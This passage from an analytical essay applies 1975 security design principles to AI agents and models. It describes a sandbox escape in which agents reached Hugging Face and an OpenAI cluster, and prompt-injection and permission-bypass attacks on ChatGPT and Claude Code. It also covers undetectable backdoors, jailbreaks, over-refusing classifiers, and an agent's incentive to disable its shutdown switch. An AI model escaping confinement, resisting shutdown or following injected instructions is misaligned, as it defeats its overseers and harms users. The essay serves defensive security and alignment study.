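He traced many of the difficulties to machine learning's assumption that a model will get the same kind of data in use as in training. An insurer's model might sort applicants into high risk of cancer, high risk of diabetes, or low risk. Given the records of someone who is merely nearsighted, it still has to choose one of the three. Attackers look for inputs like this.

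McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues (2020), in *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems*, thought Papernot had only begun to address the subject, because he concentrated on operating a system securely rather than designing one. Their analysis for the Berryville Institute identified 78 risks across nine components, from raw data to outputs. They considered data the most important, since an attacker who corrupts public data before training may not need to attack the finished system. They used ten principles adapted from a 2001 book McGraw co-wrote, and remarked that machine learning seems to go against the advice to keep things simple.

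In January 2024 BIML published a version for large language models, which lists 81 risks. McGraw and Farrow discussed 23 of these risks, all inside the foundation model, which only the few companies that can afford to build one control. A business that builds a product on somebody else's model therefore inherits risks it cannot inspect or fix.

Since then the model's place in the system has changed. Papernot's reference monitor would have stood between users and the model to protect the model and its predictions. The insurer's model could return only three answers, and the immediate harm was a wrong answer. An agent sends its own requests, so files and bank accounts now need protection from the model. Attacks have also become easier to attempt because attackers can often write them in ordinary language.

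### The model as an untrusted component

In 2025 Christodorescu and colleagues described the model as a central part of an agent's trusted computing base, and doubted that anyone could build provable defences on something so unpredictable. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, by several of the same researchers, responds by treating the model as untrusted. The monitor should then block a forbidden request whether an attacker tricked the model, the model made an error, or its training gave it bad aims.

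This turns the question back into whether this agent may read this file, which ordinary software can check. Someone still has to list the agent's possible actions and work out which ones each task requires.

The approach also covers only actions. If a chatbot's answer is itself harmful, there is no file access or payment to block. Software could withhold the answer, but another trained model would probably have to judge first whether it is harmful.

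As evidence, the researchers matched 11 real attacks on agents to the principles that the agents' designers had violated. Their table lists least privilege in six cases and insecure information flow in all 11. Controlling where information goes after its release is not one of the ten principles of 1975, although Saltzer and Schroeder discussed it as a goal and called the existing mechanisms incomplete. The matching shows that the old ideas can describe the new attacks, but because it was done after the attacks, it is weaker evidence that following those ideas would have prevented them.

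### Better models, and models too capable to confine

Developers could instead keep training models to resist attack. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges that such training can greatly reduce successful attacks, and that controls outside the model take engineering effort and can make an agent slower and less useful.

Suppose better training cut the failure rate from one in 100 to one in 10,000. An attacker making independent attempts would then need about 6,900 instead of 69 for an even chance of success. That improvement may be enough when success is worth little and the company would notice thousands of attempts, but not for an agent that can empty a bank account, especially if the attacker can practise on a copy of the same model.

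The paper also conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past a model's own separation of instructions from data. The record so far supports this but doesn't prove it, and a long run of failed attacks on some future model would be evidence against it. Either way, preventing harmful answers will have to rely heavily on training.

The opposite objection is that a sufficiently capable model will break out of whatever software confines it. An incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, gives this some support. During internal training and evaluation, OpenAI ran agents in separate sandboxes with some of the models' own safeguards disabled. The agents communicated between sandboxes and got around the limits on internet access through a shared service that supplied software packages. While pursuing their assigned tasks, and with no outside attacker directing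 them, they broke into Hugging Face's systems and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that the confinement was badly built. The package service could make unauthorized outside connections, and it let supposedly isolated agents leave messages for each other. This diagnosis is fair, and the incident does not show that confinement must fail. But large systems have flaws, and a more capable agent will find more of them. The reply is convincing for a small sandbox with few connections, but much less so for one that depends on large shared services. The incident also gives some support to better training, since part of that protection was switched off at the time.

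If an administrator removes a permission and the enforcement works, everything previously forbidden stays forbidden. This advantage of rules enforced outside the model is hard to get from training, because retraining a model to refuse one more kind of request may lead it to accept others it used to refuse.

### Writing specifications for AI

Another reply is that people can supply the missing specifications. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed this in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their approach needs a mathematical model of how the AI system affects the world, a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof that the system's effects are acceptable.

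This is close to what Saltzer and Schroeder wanted in 1975, and it is plausible where the goal is narrow. Differential privacy and a rule that no payment may exceed $5,000 can both be defined exactly. Defining "harmful" would require a model of the world that includes what people know, what they intend and what they will do with an answer. Any proof would depend on the accuracy of that model. If the model leaves out a way of misusing cleaning products, the system can be proved harmless and still help somebody misuse them that way.

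Turning ordinary language into a formal rule raises a similar problem. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes that the rule and the original wording should permit and forbid the same actions in every situation the system can reach. Because ordinary language is ambiguous, no procedure can check this directly, and according to the paper, any automated check is likely to be probabilistic. AI systems that write proofs could make verification much easier, but people would still have to decide what to prove.

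### Security reasoning without an adversary

Some critics think security is the wrong model for alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects advanced AI to kill everyone if developers continue as they are, has long urged developers to think like security engineers. Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, objected in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023) that lessons from computer security transfer poorly to machine learning. He argued that security engineers face intelligent opponents who search for any flaw, while people training a model ordinarily face no such opponent unless the training has already gone wrong and produced one.

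Machine learning and traditional computer security differ in ways that can mislead. Papernot pointed out that having several different models vote can make machine learning more secure, whereas running different versions of an operating system across a network generally harms security by adding complexity.

Pope's objection is a weak argument against using the principles to limit what agents can do. Someone who sends a company a false invoice with hidden instructions is an adversary, whatever the model is like. Some of the principles are also useful without an adversary. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended least privilege primarily to limit the damage from accidents and errors. The agents in the OpenAI incident were pursuing their assigned tasks, and nothing in the paper's account suggests that they were trying to harm anyone, but the sandbox still had to withstand their search for weak points.

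The objection is much stronger against using security failures to predict what training will produce. If someone can trick a chatbot into giving a dangerous answer, its safeguards are weak under attack, but this is poor evidence that it would set out to cause harm when nobody is trying to make it do so.

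## Economy of mechanism: small checkable parts around a very large model

Economy of mechanism is the first principle on the 1975 list, and a large trained model seems to violate it completely. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that normal use does not reveal improper paths to a file, so reviewers have to find them by inspection, and only a small mechanism can be inspected thoroughly.

Testing does not remove the need for inspection, even when testers try improper paths on purpose. Klein, Andronick and colleagues show why in *seL4* with a tiny program that divides x by y if x is less than y, and otherwise divides y by x. Testing it with x = 4 and y = 2, and then with x = 8 and y = 16, runs every line and takes every branch without an error. The program still divides by zero when x is −1 and y is 0. Any tester would think of that case here, but in a large program nobody can be sure of having thought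 of every such case.

### A kernel with a proof

The microkernel seL4, the example used in the study of Linux flaws, shows how thoroughly a small mechanism can be checked. It has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly. In 2009, Klein and colleagues finished a computer-checked proof that the C code does what its specification requires and nothing else.

Klein and colleagues wrote the kernel's specification at two levels. The upper level defines what each operation does but leaves some choices open, such as which of the ready programs to run. The lower level specifies how the kernel chooses, by priority and then by turns. They proved that the lower level allows only what the upper level allows, and that the C code does only what the lower level allows. If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel cannot overflow a buffer or freeze in the middle of a request.

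The work also provided some evidence for the 1975 argument. Comparing the C code with the lower specification exposed 160 bugs, many of them serious enough to crash the kernel or create a security hole. Testing, early use and automatic analysis, the methods that most software relies on, had found only 16 of these, though more thorough testing might have found more.

The proof was 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years, while designing and writing the kernel took two and a half. Nearly half of the 20 went into general tools and methods, and the team expected the proof for a similar kernel to take about six. One change affected less than five percent of the code but took about a person-year to re-verify, because it invalidated facts that proofs throughout the kernel depended on.

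The designers kept the kernel simple partly by moving device drivers and the software that decides how to share out memory into ordinary programs outside it. The team therefore had to prove only that the kernel's memory mechanism works, not that any policy for using it makes sense.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what could still go wrong. The hardware might not behave as the proof supposes, or there might be a mistake in the assembly code or in some 1,200 lines of start-up code. A device that writes directly to memory could overwrite the kernel. Proofcraft (2026), a verification company, completed a proof in August that seL4 on 64-bit Arm processors stops a program from learning information without authorization. That proof does not cover information that leaks through the timing of events.

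The seL4 project reports that since 2009 nobody has found a functional defect in the kernel's verified code, while people have found small defects in every kind of its unverified code. This is the developers' own account, but the contrast is persuasive because both kinds of code come from the same project.

### A trillion numbers

Leading developers rarely publish the size of their models, but in 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot disclosed that Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A reviewer who read one parameter every second without stopping would need about 31,700 years to finish, and would learn very little because a single parameter means almost nothing by itself.

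The program that runs a model can be much smaller than seL4. For example, llama2.c, by the programmer Andrej Karpathy, runs small language models with about 700 lines of C. Somebody could prove that those lines do their arithmetic correctly, but nobody could predict the model's output from that proof, because the output depends on the parameters. The parameters make up most of the mechanism, and a count of lines of code leaves them out.

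Researchers can prove some things about the parameters too. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied networks with 300 internal units each, built for a prototype system that keeps drones from colliding with other aircraft. They proved, for example, that within a stated range of speeds and distances, a network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Each unit either passes on its input or outputs zero, so 300 units allow up to 2^300 combinations, and the method has to rule out huge groups of them at once. They also showed that proving such properties is NP-complete in general, so no known method stays fast on every large network.

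Later tools can handle much larger networks when the question is narrow enough. By 2022 the field's annual competition included an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, where the task was to determine whether small changes to a particular picture could change the classifier's answer. Such a proof covers only that picture and its near copies. Chatbots are harder to verify partly because of their size, and also because nobody has an exact specification of "harmful" to prove anything against.

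### Reading a network

Interpretability researchers try to work out how a network produces its answers, which is the closest thing to reading its code. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they saw the model represent Texas before answering "Austin". Their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

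This is real progress, but each trace starts from a prompt someone chose. It can explain a path already taken, whereas Saltzer and Schroeder wanted inspection to find the paths that nobody takes in normal use.

Another approach is to train a model that is easier to read. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) by forcing most of a model's parameters to be zero, so that each unit connects to only a few others. They isolated the parts that perform simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a piece of text in a program. These parts were about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model of similar ability.

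Making a model sparser applies economy of mechanism to the model itself, but sparser models were less capable for their size. Gao and colleagues also had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters, and Kimi K2 is more than ten thousand times larger than that.

### Backdoors that nobody can feasibly find

A dishonest trainer may be able to hide a backdoor in a network even from someone with complete access to it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) showed how in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. Anyone with the backdoor's secret key can change the network's answer by altering the input very slightly.

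Their first construction works with any classifier. It adds a hidden check for a digital signature in the fine details of the input. Only the holder of a secret key can produce that signature, so a tester without the key would have to forge one to find even one input that sets off the backdoor. Testing will therefore not find the backdoor as long as secure digital signatures exist, which much of internet security already assumes. A reviewer who examined the network's structure might still notice the added check.

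In the second construction, the dishonest trainer changes only the random numbers that a particular training method uses. Even a reviewer who has the finished network and all its training data cannot feasibly tell it from an honestly trained one without solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is hard.

The second result covers simple networks with one layer of random features, and a related result rests on a different assumption. Neither shows that today's language models contain such backdoors, or that a backdoor in one would be equally hard to find. But they rule out a general method for verifying by inspection that a network from an untrusted source has no backdoor. A defender may sometimes be able to weaken a backdoor without finding it, for example by running the network on randomly altered copies of each input.

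### A small enforcer around a large model

Because of these limits, designers of secure agents usually leave the model large and make only the part that enforces the rules small. The proof of the seL4 kernel shows why this can work. Klein and colleagues assume that programs running on the kernel may do anything with the memory they can reach, so the proof covers correct, faulty and malicious programs. It would also cover a program containing a trained model, without anyone having to understand the model.

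The company whose assistant pays invoices could aim for a similar guarantee. A programmer could prove that the payment service enforces its $5,000 limit for every possible request.

The proof would guarantee only that rule. If the false $88,000 invoice came from an approved supplier, the assistant could still pay it in 18 instalments, each below the limit. The company could add a monthly limit, which is also easy to check. But an enforcer can stay small only if its rules are easy to check, and refusing unreasonable invoices would probably require another trained model to judge them.

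### When small parts pile up

AI products often contain several safeguards. An agent may have written instructions, a filter on its inputs, a guard model (a trained model that judges whether to allow another model's input, output or action), permission rules, and a sandbox. All but the guard model may be fairly simple, but the combination can be hard to check.

Suppose someone at the company, to save typing, lets the assistant add new suppliers to the approved list. This rule and the rule that only approved suppliers get paid are both short, and a reviewer who read either one alone would find nothing wrong. Together, they let someone who deceives the assistant by email get added to the list and then paid.

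*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of fragmentation in current products. For example, Microsoft's governance toolkit for agents runs its policy engine in the same process as the agents, so the boundary between them is weak. Other products check the details of a tool call but cannot control what happens in a second program that the tool starts. The paper proposes a single mandatory layer that controls identity, inputs, memory and actions, which would make it harder to bypass one safeguard by going through another. But a layer that also has to assess the risk in ordinary language will be difficult to keep small enough to analyse completely.

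A stack can still be checkable if the guarantee depends on only one part of it. When the payment service enforces the limit and the company has no other way to send money, a reviewer can ignore the filter, the guard model and the assistant's instructions, because the limit would hold even if they all failed. The reviewer does have to check who can change the limit. Similarly, seL4 isolates two programs only if whoever sets up the system has not let them write to each other's memory. Some guarantees depend on more than one part. To ensure that the assistant never reveals one supplier's prices to another, the company may have to consider every part that handles the text.

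### When AI writes the proofs

Until recently, checking programs by mathematical proof (formal verification) took too much work for most software. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) calculated that each line of seL4 had required 23 lines of proof and half a person-day of work. He expected AI to make formal verification mainstream.

The labor needed for formal verification has since fallen quickly. According to a presentation by Lean (2026), the project behind the programming language and proof assistant of the same name, Ilya Sergey used Anthropic's Claude to help verify a safety check in the programming language Move in 27 working days, instead of an estimated five to six months. New proof strategies still required human insight.

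*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) describes an agent that needed no expert help. It proved all 4,257 theorems it was given from the core of Iris, a library for proving things about programs that share memory. One such theorem can take an expert days to prove. Earlier automatic systems had mostly proved between 12 and 48 percent of easier theorems. Human proofs of the Iris theorems were already public, so the model may have seen them in training, but the agent also proved 72 theorems that nobody had yet ported to Lean.

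This design also puts a small checking mechanism around a large model. The agent can write anything, and a small proof checker checks whether the proof is valid. The surrounding software stops the agent from cheating, for example by assuming what it has to prove or by dropping a theorem from the list.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries. According to a Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the specifications came from existing tests that feed a library many unusual inputs. Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes would cause a failure, and found hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed. The proofs totaled about 180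 million lines, with roughly 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions.

No one has to read 180 million lines of proof if the checker works and the theorems mean what people think they mean. Large mechanisms can then be checked, and economy of mechanism matters most for the checker and the specification.

AI agents have found flaws in Lean's own proof checker, as Lean's creator reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026). Lean now comes with four additional checkers, so that a mistake in one is less likely to let a false proof through. Claude wrote one of them and proved it consistent, under heavy human supervision. Size is also becoming a problem. One project has more than 50 million lines, and de Moura says the current way of running independent checkers doesn't scale that far.

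Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) warns that AI-written proofs need further tests before anyone relies on Lean's acceptance of them. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that the parts of the specification people had to read, the definitions and theorem statements, were harder to produce than the proofs, because Claude's versions worked but were difficult to follow. In *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026), AI wrote both the specifications and the proofs with almost no human work. It produced more than 1,200 theorems about three programs and found real bugs in a drone autopilot. This is a good way to find bugs, but someone still has to read the theorems to know what they establish.

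A proof also covers only the parts of a system that were verified, as with seL4. AI agents built and verified a Lean version of zlib, a widely used compression program. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes how a Claude agent attacked it with about 105 million test runs. The agent found no memory errors in the program's own code, but it found a buffer overflow in the software that runs every Lean program. It also found a 156-byte file that could crash the unverified part that opens archives.

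Writing a whole program together with its proof was still difficult for agents in August 2026, when *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 43 projects. The best agent completed 27. Agents sometimes made the proof easier by replacing a complicated algorithm with a simpler one that met the same specification, which is consistent with Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of economy of mechanism. On harder projects, their changes to one part of the program often broke proofs elsewhere.

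Meanwhile, AI can write code without proofs very cheaply. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) describes a 100,000-line compiler that Anthropic's agents wrote in two weeks for under $20,000, and that nobody was formally verifying. At seL4's rate, proving it correct would have taken about 200 person-years. AI has greatly reduced the work of writing such proofs, but developers still have to decide to do it. If AI extends an enforcer every time somebody wants a new permission, the enforcer could soon become too large for anyone to read, so its developers would need to require a proof with each change and read the specification themselves.

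## Fail-safe defaults: refusing unless permitted

Even the developers of a small, well-verified enforcer have to decide what it does with a request its rules don't cover. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted it to refuse. They thought designers should look for reasons to grant access, and that those who look for reasons to refuse it start from the wrong psychological base.

### Twenty mistakes on a list of commands

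Suppose an agent works on a computer with 1,000 commands, and the person who lists its permitted or forbidden commands mistakenly omits 20. If the list is an allowlist, the agent can't run 20 harmless commands. Tasks that need them fail, users complain, and somebody adds them. If the list is a denylist, the agent can run 20 dangerous commands. Ordinary tasks don't need these, so nobody complains, and an attacker, who needs only one, may still have all 20 available a year later.

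Refusing by default protects against commands that reviewers have overlooked, but not against commands they have misjudged. Suppose reviewers examine all 1,000 commands and mistake 10 dangerous ones for harmless. An allowlist and a denylist based on their verdicts would both permit those 10. The two lists differ only on commands that nobody has judged. If a software update adds 50 of those, the allowlist refuses them all, while the denylist permits them all.

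AI systems encounter cases that nobody has judged far more often than file systems do, because the requests they receive and the actions they can take are open-ended.

### Refusals as a learned denylist

Developers train a chatbot to help with requests in general, and use examples to teach it which kinds to refuse. The result works much like a denylist, although nobody can read the list. One advantage over a written list is that the model may refuse a harmful request its trainers never thought of, if the request resembles their examples. When a request resembles none of them, the model will tend to answer.

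Filters that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs are usually trained models too, and have the same weakness. Microsoft trained and tested its Azure OpenAI filters for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm on eight languages, according to its *Content filtering*, which describes the service as of 2024. The filters also ran on other languages, but Microsoft warned their quality might vary and told customers to do their own testing. A threat in Swahili would get through if the filter failed to recognise it.

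Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that an outside partner sent the model harmful requests about cyberattacks, using 30 publicly known techniques for getting around safeguards, and that the model complied with none of them. Within days of the release, researchers at Amazon found another technique, which led the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company trained a new classifier that blocks this technique more than 99 percent of the time. In effect, Anthropic added an entry to its denylist after somebody reported that it was missing. The omission apparently did little harm, since Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities.

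Nobody complains about a gap in a denylist, so developers have to pay people to look for one. In over 1,000 hours of testing, Anthropic's bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak, a technique that removes a model's safeguards almost entirely. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

A bank could limit its chatbot to questions about accounts and refuse everything else. A general assistant would lose most of its value if it worked that way, but Anthropic came close to this approach in a few sensitive subjects. Fable 5's classifiers deliberately blocked many requests that were probably harmless, which the company calls a safety margin, so a request about cybersecurity had to look clearly safe to pass. This amounts to refusal by default within the subject, but it depends on the classifiers recognising the subject, because Fable 5 answers anything they don't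 flag.

This caution made Fable 5 much less useful for biology. At launch, Anthropic blocked it from answering almost all biology questions and sent them to a weaker model. Anthropic argues, reasonably, that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole release by weeks or months. In August, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), it rewrote the classifier's rules to permit more harmless uses, such as interpreting lab results, and retrained it. In Anthropic's tests, this reduced diverted biology requests by about 85 percent, but that figure doesn't measure how many harmful requests the new classifier misses. The model was still unsuitable for professional drug development.

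Refusing too much can also do harm. In *Azure OpenAI content filter 400 errors*, a developer complains to Microsoft about a health chatbot whose filter allowed the question "Are vaccines safe?" but blocked users who had heard that vaccines cause autism and asked if it was true. The developer noticed the mistake and reported it, as the 1975 argument predicts, but until Microsoft or the developer fixed it, the users who most needed a correct answer did not get one.

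### Permitted commands that did too much

Real allowlists are more practical for tools and network connections, because ordinary software can compare each request with a written list. One attack described in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* worked partly because ChatGPT's Mac app could contact any server at any time. Instructions hidden in a document or website made the app send the user's later conversations to the attacker. A short list of permitted servers would probably have prevented this.

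Refusing by default is not enough if the permissions are too broad. In *SkillGuard*, Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested a system that controls "skills", which are packages of instructions and scripts that people add to agents. The system denies any operation that nobody has explicitly authorized. The success rate of attacks fell from 36.7 to 18 percent when the malicious instructions were obvious, and from 35.3 to 20.7 percent when they blended in with the rest of the skill. Agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before on two of the three platforms, and slightly fewer on the other. Pan and colleagues concluded from the errors that some high-risk permissions need narrower limits.

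The flaw in Claude Code that let the "ping" command leak secret keys is an example of a permission that was too broad. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-55284* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, attributes the flaw to an "overly broad allowlist of safe commands" and rates its severity 7.1 out of 10. Whoever approved ping presumably considered what programmers use it for, but not everything it can do. An allowlist offers no protection against this kind of mistake. Users had no reason to complain, because ping worked as they expected.

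In *Pwning Claude Code in 8 Different Ways*, the security engineer RyotaK (2026) describes eight ways to make Claude Code run arbitrary commands without the user's approval. Claude Code let the agent run several commands without approval because they normally only read data. Some of these commands have options that do more than read data, so Anthropic had added a denylist of dangerous options. A product can therefore appear to use an allowlist of commands while its security depends on a denylist of their options. Anthropic later replaced the denylist with an allowlist.

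Some permission rules allow nearly everything. For example, a rule that lets an agent run any Python program also lets it delete files, contact servers or start other programs. According to *Claude Code Auto Mode*, the agent drops such rules when a user switches to the mode in which a classifier reviews its actions, because the rules would let actions skip that review.

Allowlists also tend to grow. Apache Magpie's *Sandbox troubleshooting* lists ordinary tasks that fail because a sandbox for Claude Code is too strict. The failures are easy to notice but hard to diagnose, because they look like unrelated bugs, such as an error that an address is already in use. Each fix widens what the sandbox allows. Users have a reason to report every missing permission but hardly any reason to report an unnecessary one, so somebody has to review the list even when everything works.

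### When the safeguard itself breaks

When a safeguard crashes or takes too long to respond, it fails closed if the system refuses requests and fails open if the system lets them through. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle favors failing closed, and they meant it to apply to a mechanism's inner workings as well as to the rules users see.

When a safeguard fails, deployed systems may either block actions or allow them, and one product can do both. According to finisky's *Inside Claude Code's YOLO Classifier*, the classifier that reviews Claude Code's actions blocks an action whenever the check times out, produces an error or returns an unreadable answer. But if Claude Code's sandbox can't start, for example because a component is missing, the agent by default runs commands without it. Anthropic offers a setting that makes the program exit instead, for organisations that rely on the sandbox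 for security.

Microsoft's filters also failed open in 2024. If they were down or too slow, the customer's request went through unfiltered, with an error message attached to the result. The customer's software could check for that message and withhold the answer, but only if its programmers had written it to do so.

Companies understandably let filters fail open, because a fault in a filter would otherwise take down every product that depends on it. But an attacker who can overload a filter that fails open can turn it off. If the filter fails closed, an attacker can block legitimate work instead. Fable 5's classifiers check the files and web pages the model reads as well as the user's messages, so somebody could interrupt the model's work by planting text that triggers them. Blocking legitimate use is also a security violation, so the better choice depends on which failure would do more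 harm. A payment service should stop paying if it can't check payments, but a tutoring program could reasonably keep answering arithmetic questions.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes that companies' agents fail closed by default. One component decides whether an action is allowed, and the company's network, identity, device and data controls enforce the decision. If any control that must act beforehand fails, the action does not go ahead. For low-stakes actions, however, a slow control may finish afterwards, and the system tries to reverse the action if that control fails. Tallam tested the decision component but has not yet tested the whole design with live agents.

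When Fable 5's classifiers flagged a request, the response fell between permitting and refusing it. Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, answered instead, and Anthropic told the user about the switch. This happened in under 5 percent of sessions on average. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, users can turn switching off, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation. For companies that connect their own software to the model, a flagged request stops unless they have set up a fallback.

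Falling back to a weaker model is more useful than refusing, but it is safe only if that model can't do serious harm with the same request. Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Sending a request to it therefore withholds only Fable 5's extra ability, which was Anthropic's main concern.

Three days after the launch, Anthropic had to apply a much stricter default. The US government ordered it to deny foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on July 1, after the government lifted the order. Failing closed ensured compliance, but Americans, whom the order did not cover, also lost access for almost three weeks.

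### Stopping an agent halfway

Refusing to open a file leaves the file as it was, but if a system refuses the fourth of an agent's seven steps, the agent has already carried out the first three and their effects remain.

Suppose an agent is converting 10,000 customer records to a new format, and a safeguard stops it after 6,000. The company's old software can't read the converted records, and its new software can't read the rest. Databases can often group changes so that all or none of them take effect, but that would not recall emails the agent has already sent to customers. Stopping can be worse in medicine. If an agent controls a drug pump, cutting off the drug may be as dangerous as giving too much.

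Some machines have an obvious safe state. Many trains brake automatically if they lose air pressure, but an aircraft in flight can't stop. Even the shop emergency exit in Smith's example has two defaults, because it keeps outsiders out but must let people inside escape from a fire. For an agent, the safe state depends on the task, so designers need to work it out before the agent starts.

Tallam replaces the choice between allowing and denying an action with six ways to intervene. The system can pause the agent, refer the decision to someone with more authority, reduce the agent's permissions, change the proposed action, delay it until a condition is met, or undo what the agent has done.

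Pausing would suit the record conversion if nobody needed the records for an hour, but it would not suit the drug pump. Asking a person works if one is available and understands the situation. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval after its classifier blocks it three times in a row or 20 times in a session. If the user has gone home, the agent will wait until morning. A request for approval therefore needs a time limit, and somebody has to decide in advance what happens when it runs out.

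To undo its work, a system needs a copy of the earlier state or an opposite action for each step. Tallam points out that some actions have no opposite, and recommends identifying these in advance and requiring explicit permission for them. Undoing also becomes difficult when several agents work at once, because another agent may already have updated some of the converted records, and restoring the old copies would erase its changes.

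Handing over control is often the best option for equipment that must keep running. The drug pump could switch to a simple program that continues the last dose a doctor approved and sounds an alarm. This program would be small enough to verify, but continuing the dose is safe only while the patient's condition stays much the same.

Designers can avoid some of these problems by making the system refuse earlier. Tallam's design checks the agent's whole plan before the first step, when a refusal leaves nothing to repair. The system could then check that the agent has every permission the conversion needs. But agents often discover further steps as they work, so some refusals will still come partway through the task.

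### Shutdown as a default

Some alignment researchers apply the idea of a safe default to an advanced AI system as a whole. They argue that the system should let its operators switch it off or correct it, whatever it is trying to do, and they call this property corrigibility. Developers can't list every way a very capable system might go wrong, just as they can't list every dangerous command. Accepting shutdown would protect people from mistakes nobody anticipated, including mistakes in the system's goals.

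The main difficulty is that a system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off. Suppose an agent tries to maximise its expected score, and gets 100 points for finishing a task and none otherwise. If an operator has a 5 percent chance of stopping it first, its expected score is 95 points, and disabling the switch would raise this to 100.

The designers could award the agent points for being shut down, but the right number is hard to choose. Below 100 points, the agent still does better by disabling the switch. At exactly 100, it has no reason either to disable the switch or to keep it working. At 110, it does better when the operators stop it, so it has a reason to alarm them into doing so.

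Today's trained models don't necessarily maximise a score in this way, and developers can train them to accept shutdown. But accepting shutdown would be another learned tendency, so it is safer to also put the switch outside the model, for example by letting operators revoke the agent's permissions or cut its power. The switch then belongs to the trusted computing base. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* requires any part of that base that the agent can reach to withstand a deliberate attack by the agent.

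An external switch does not remove the danger of stopping halfway. The agent running the drug pump may have a good reason to ask for more time, but if it can postpone shutdown whenever it gives a good reason, it does not really accept shutdown. Operators could allow it a fixed period, say 60 seconds, to hand over the pump, and then cut the agent's power whether or not it has finished. The backup program must then be able to take over without the agent's help.

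## Complete mediation: checking every action of an agent with open-ended tools

Cutting the power stops an agent whatever it is doing, because everything it does needs power. Most rules can't be enforced at a single point like this. For example, a company that forbids its agent to send supplier prices to outsiders has to check every way the agent could send them.

Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation requires a system to check every access and to have a foolproof way of identifying who is making each request. Designers should also be wary of reusing the results of earlier checks. These requirements are harder to meet for an agent than for a file system.

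### Many routes to one effect

The invoice assistant could reveal a price by email. If it also has a browser and a command line, it could type the price into a web form, put it in the address of a page it visits, or write a short program that sends it. A check on the email tool would miss these other three methods.

The company's rule is about prices, but software that could enforce it, such as the operating system, can detect only that a program opened a connection and sent some bytes, not whether those bytes contain a price. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this mismatch the semantic gap. Conventional systems have layers, so designers can put each rule in the layer that has the information to apply it. For example, the operating system controls which files a browser may write, and the browser controls which website receives which cookies. An agent turns an English sentence into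 a low-level command with no such layers in between.

Checking tool calls comes closer to complete mediation, because software can then inspect an email's recipient and text. But this check misses what the tool does once it runs. A check on requests to the operating system can detect those actions but miss what led to them. For example, it may detect that the agent is writing to a file it is allowed to change, but not that the contents came from a false note planted in the agent's memory. Zou and colleagues propose linking the two checks, so that the operating system limits every program a tool starts to the permissions granted for that tool call.

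The gap is widest for agents that operate a computer through its screen, because a request to click contains only coordinates. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) note that a click at a given position might log in, delete data or open a malicious website, depending on what is on the screen.

A crude check in the right place can make up for some of this. If all network traffic has to pass through a gateway that permits only five servers, the limit applies whether the agent uses email, a browser or its own program. This works only if the agent can't get around the gateway. OpenAI's agents found a way around theirs when they reached Hugging Face through a service meant for software packages. The gateway also can't stop the agent from misusing a permitted server. If the company's mail server is one of the five, the agent can still send prices out by email.

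### Finding out who is asking

A payment service can reliably verify that a request came from the company's assistant, but not whether the bookkeeper or an email prompted it, because the model receives text from both in one stream.

Delegation makes the question harder. A bookkeeper may instruct a planning agent, which instructs a second agent, which calls a tool that calls a third agent. According to Tallam, existing authorization software typically records only one member of this chain, usually the latest caller. Tallam's design attaches the whole chain to each request and permits only actions that every member is allowed to take. This would stop a junior employee from using an agent to reach the payroll, but it would not stop the false invoice, because the bookkeeper has authority to pay.

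### "Always allow"

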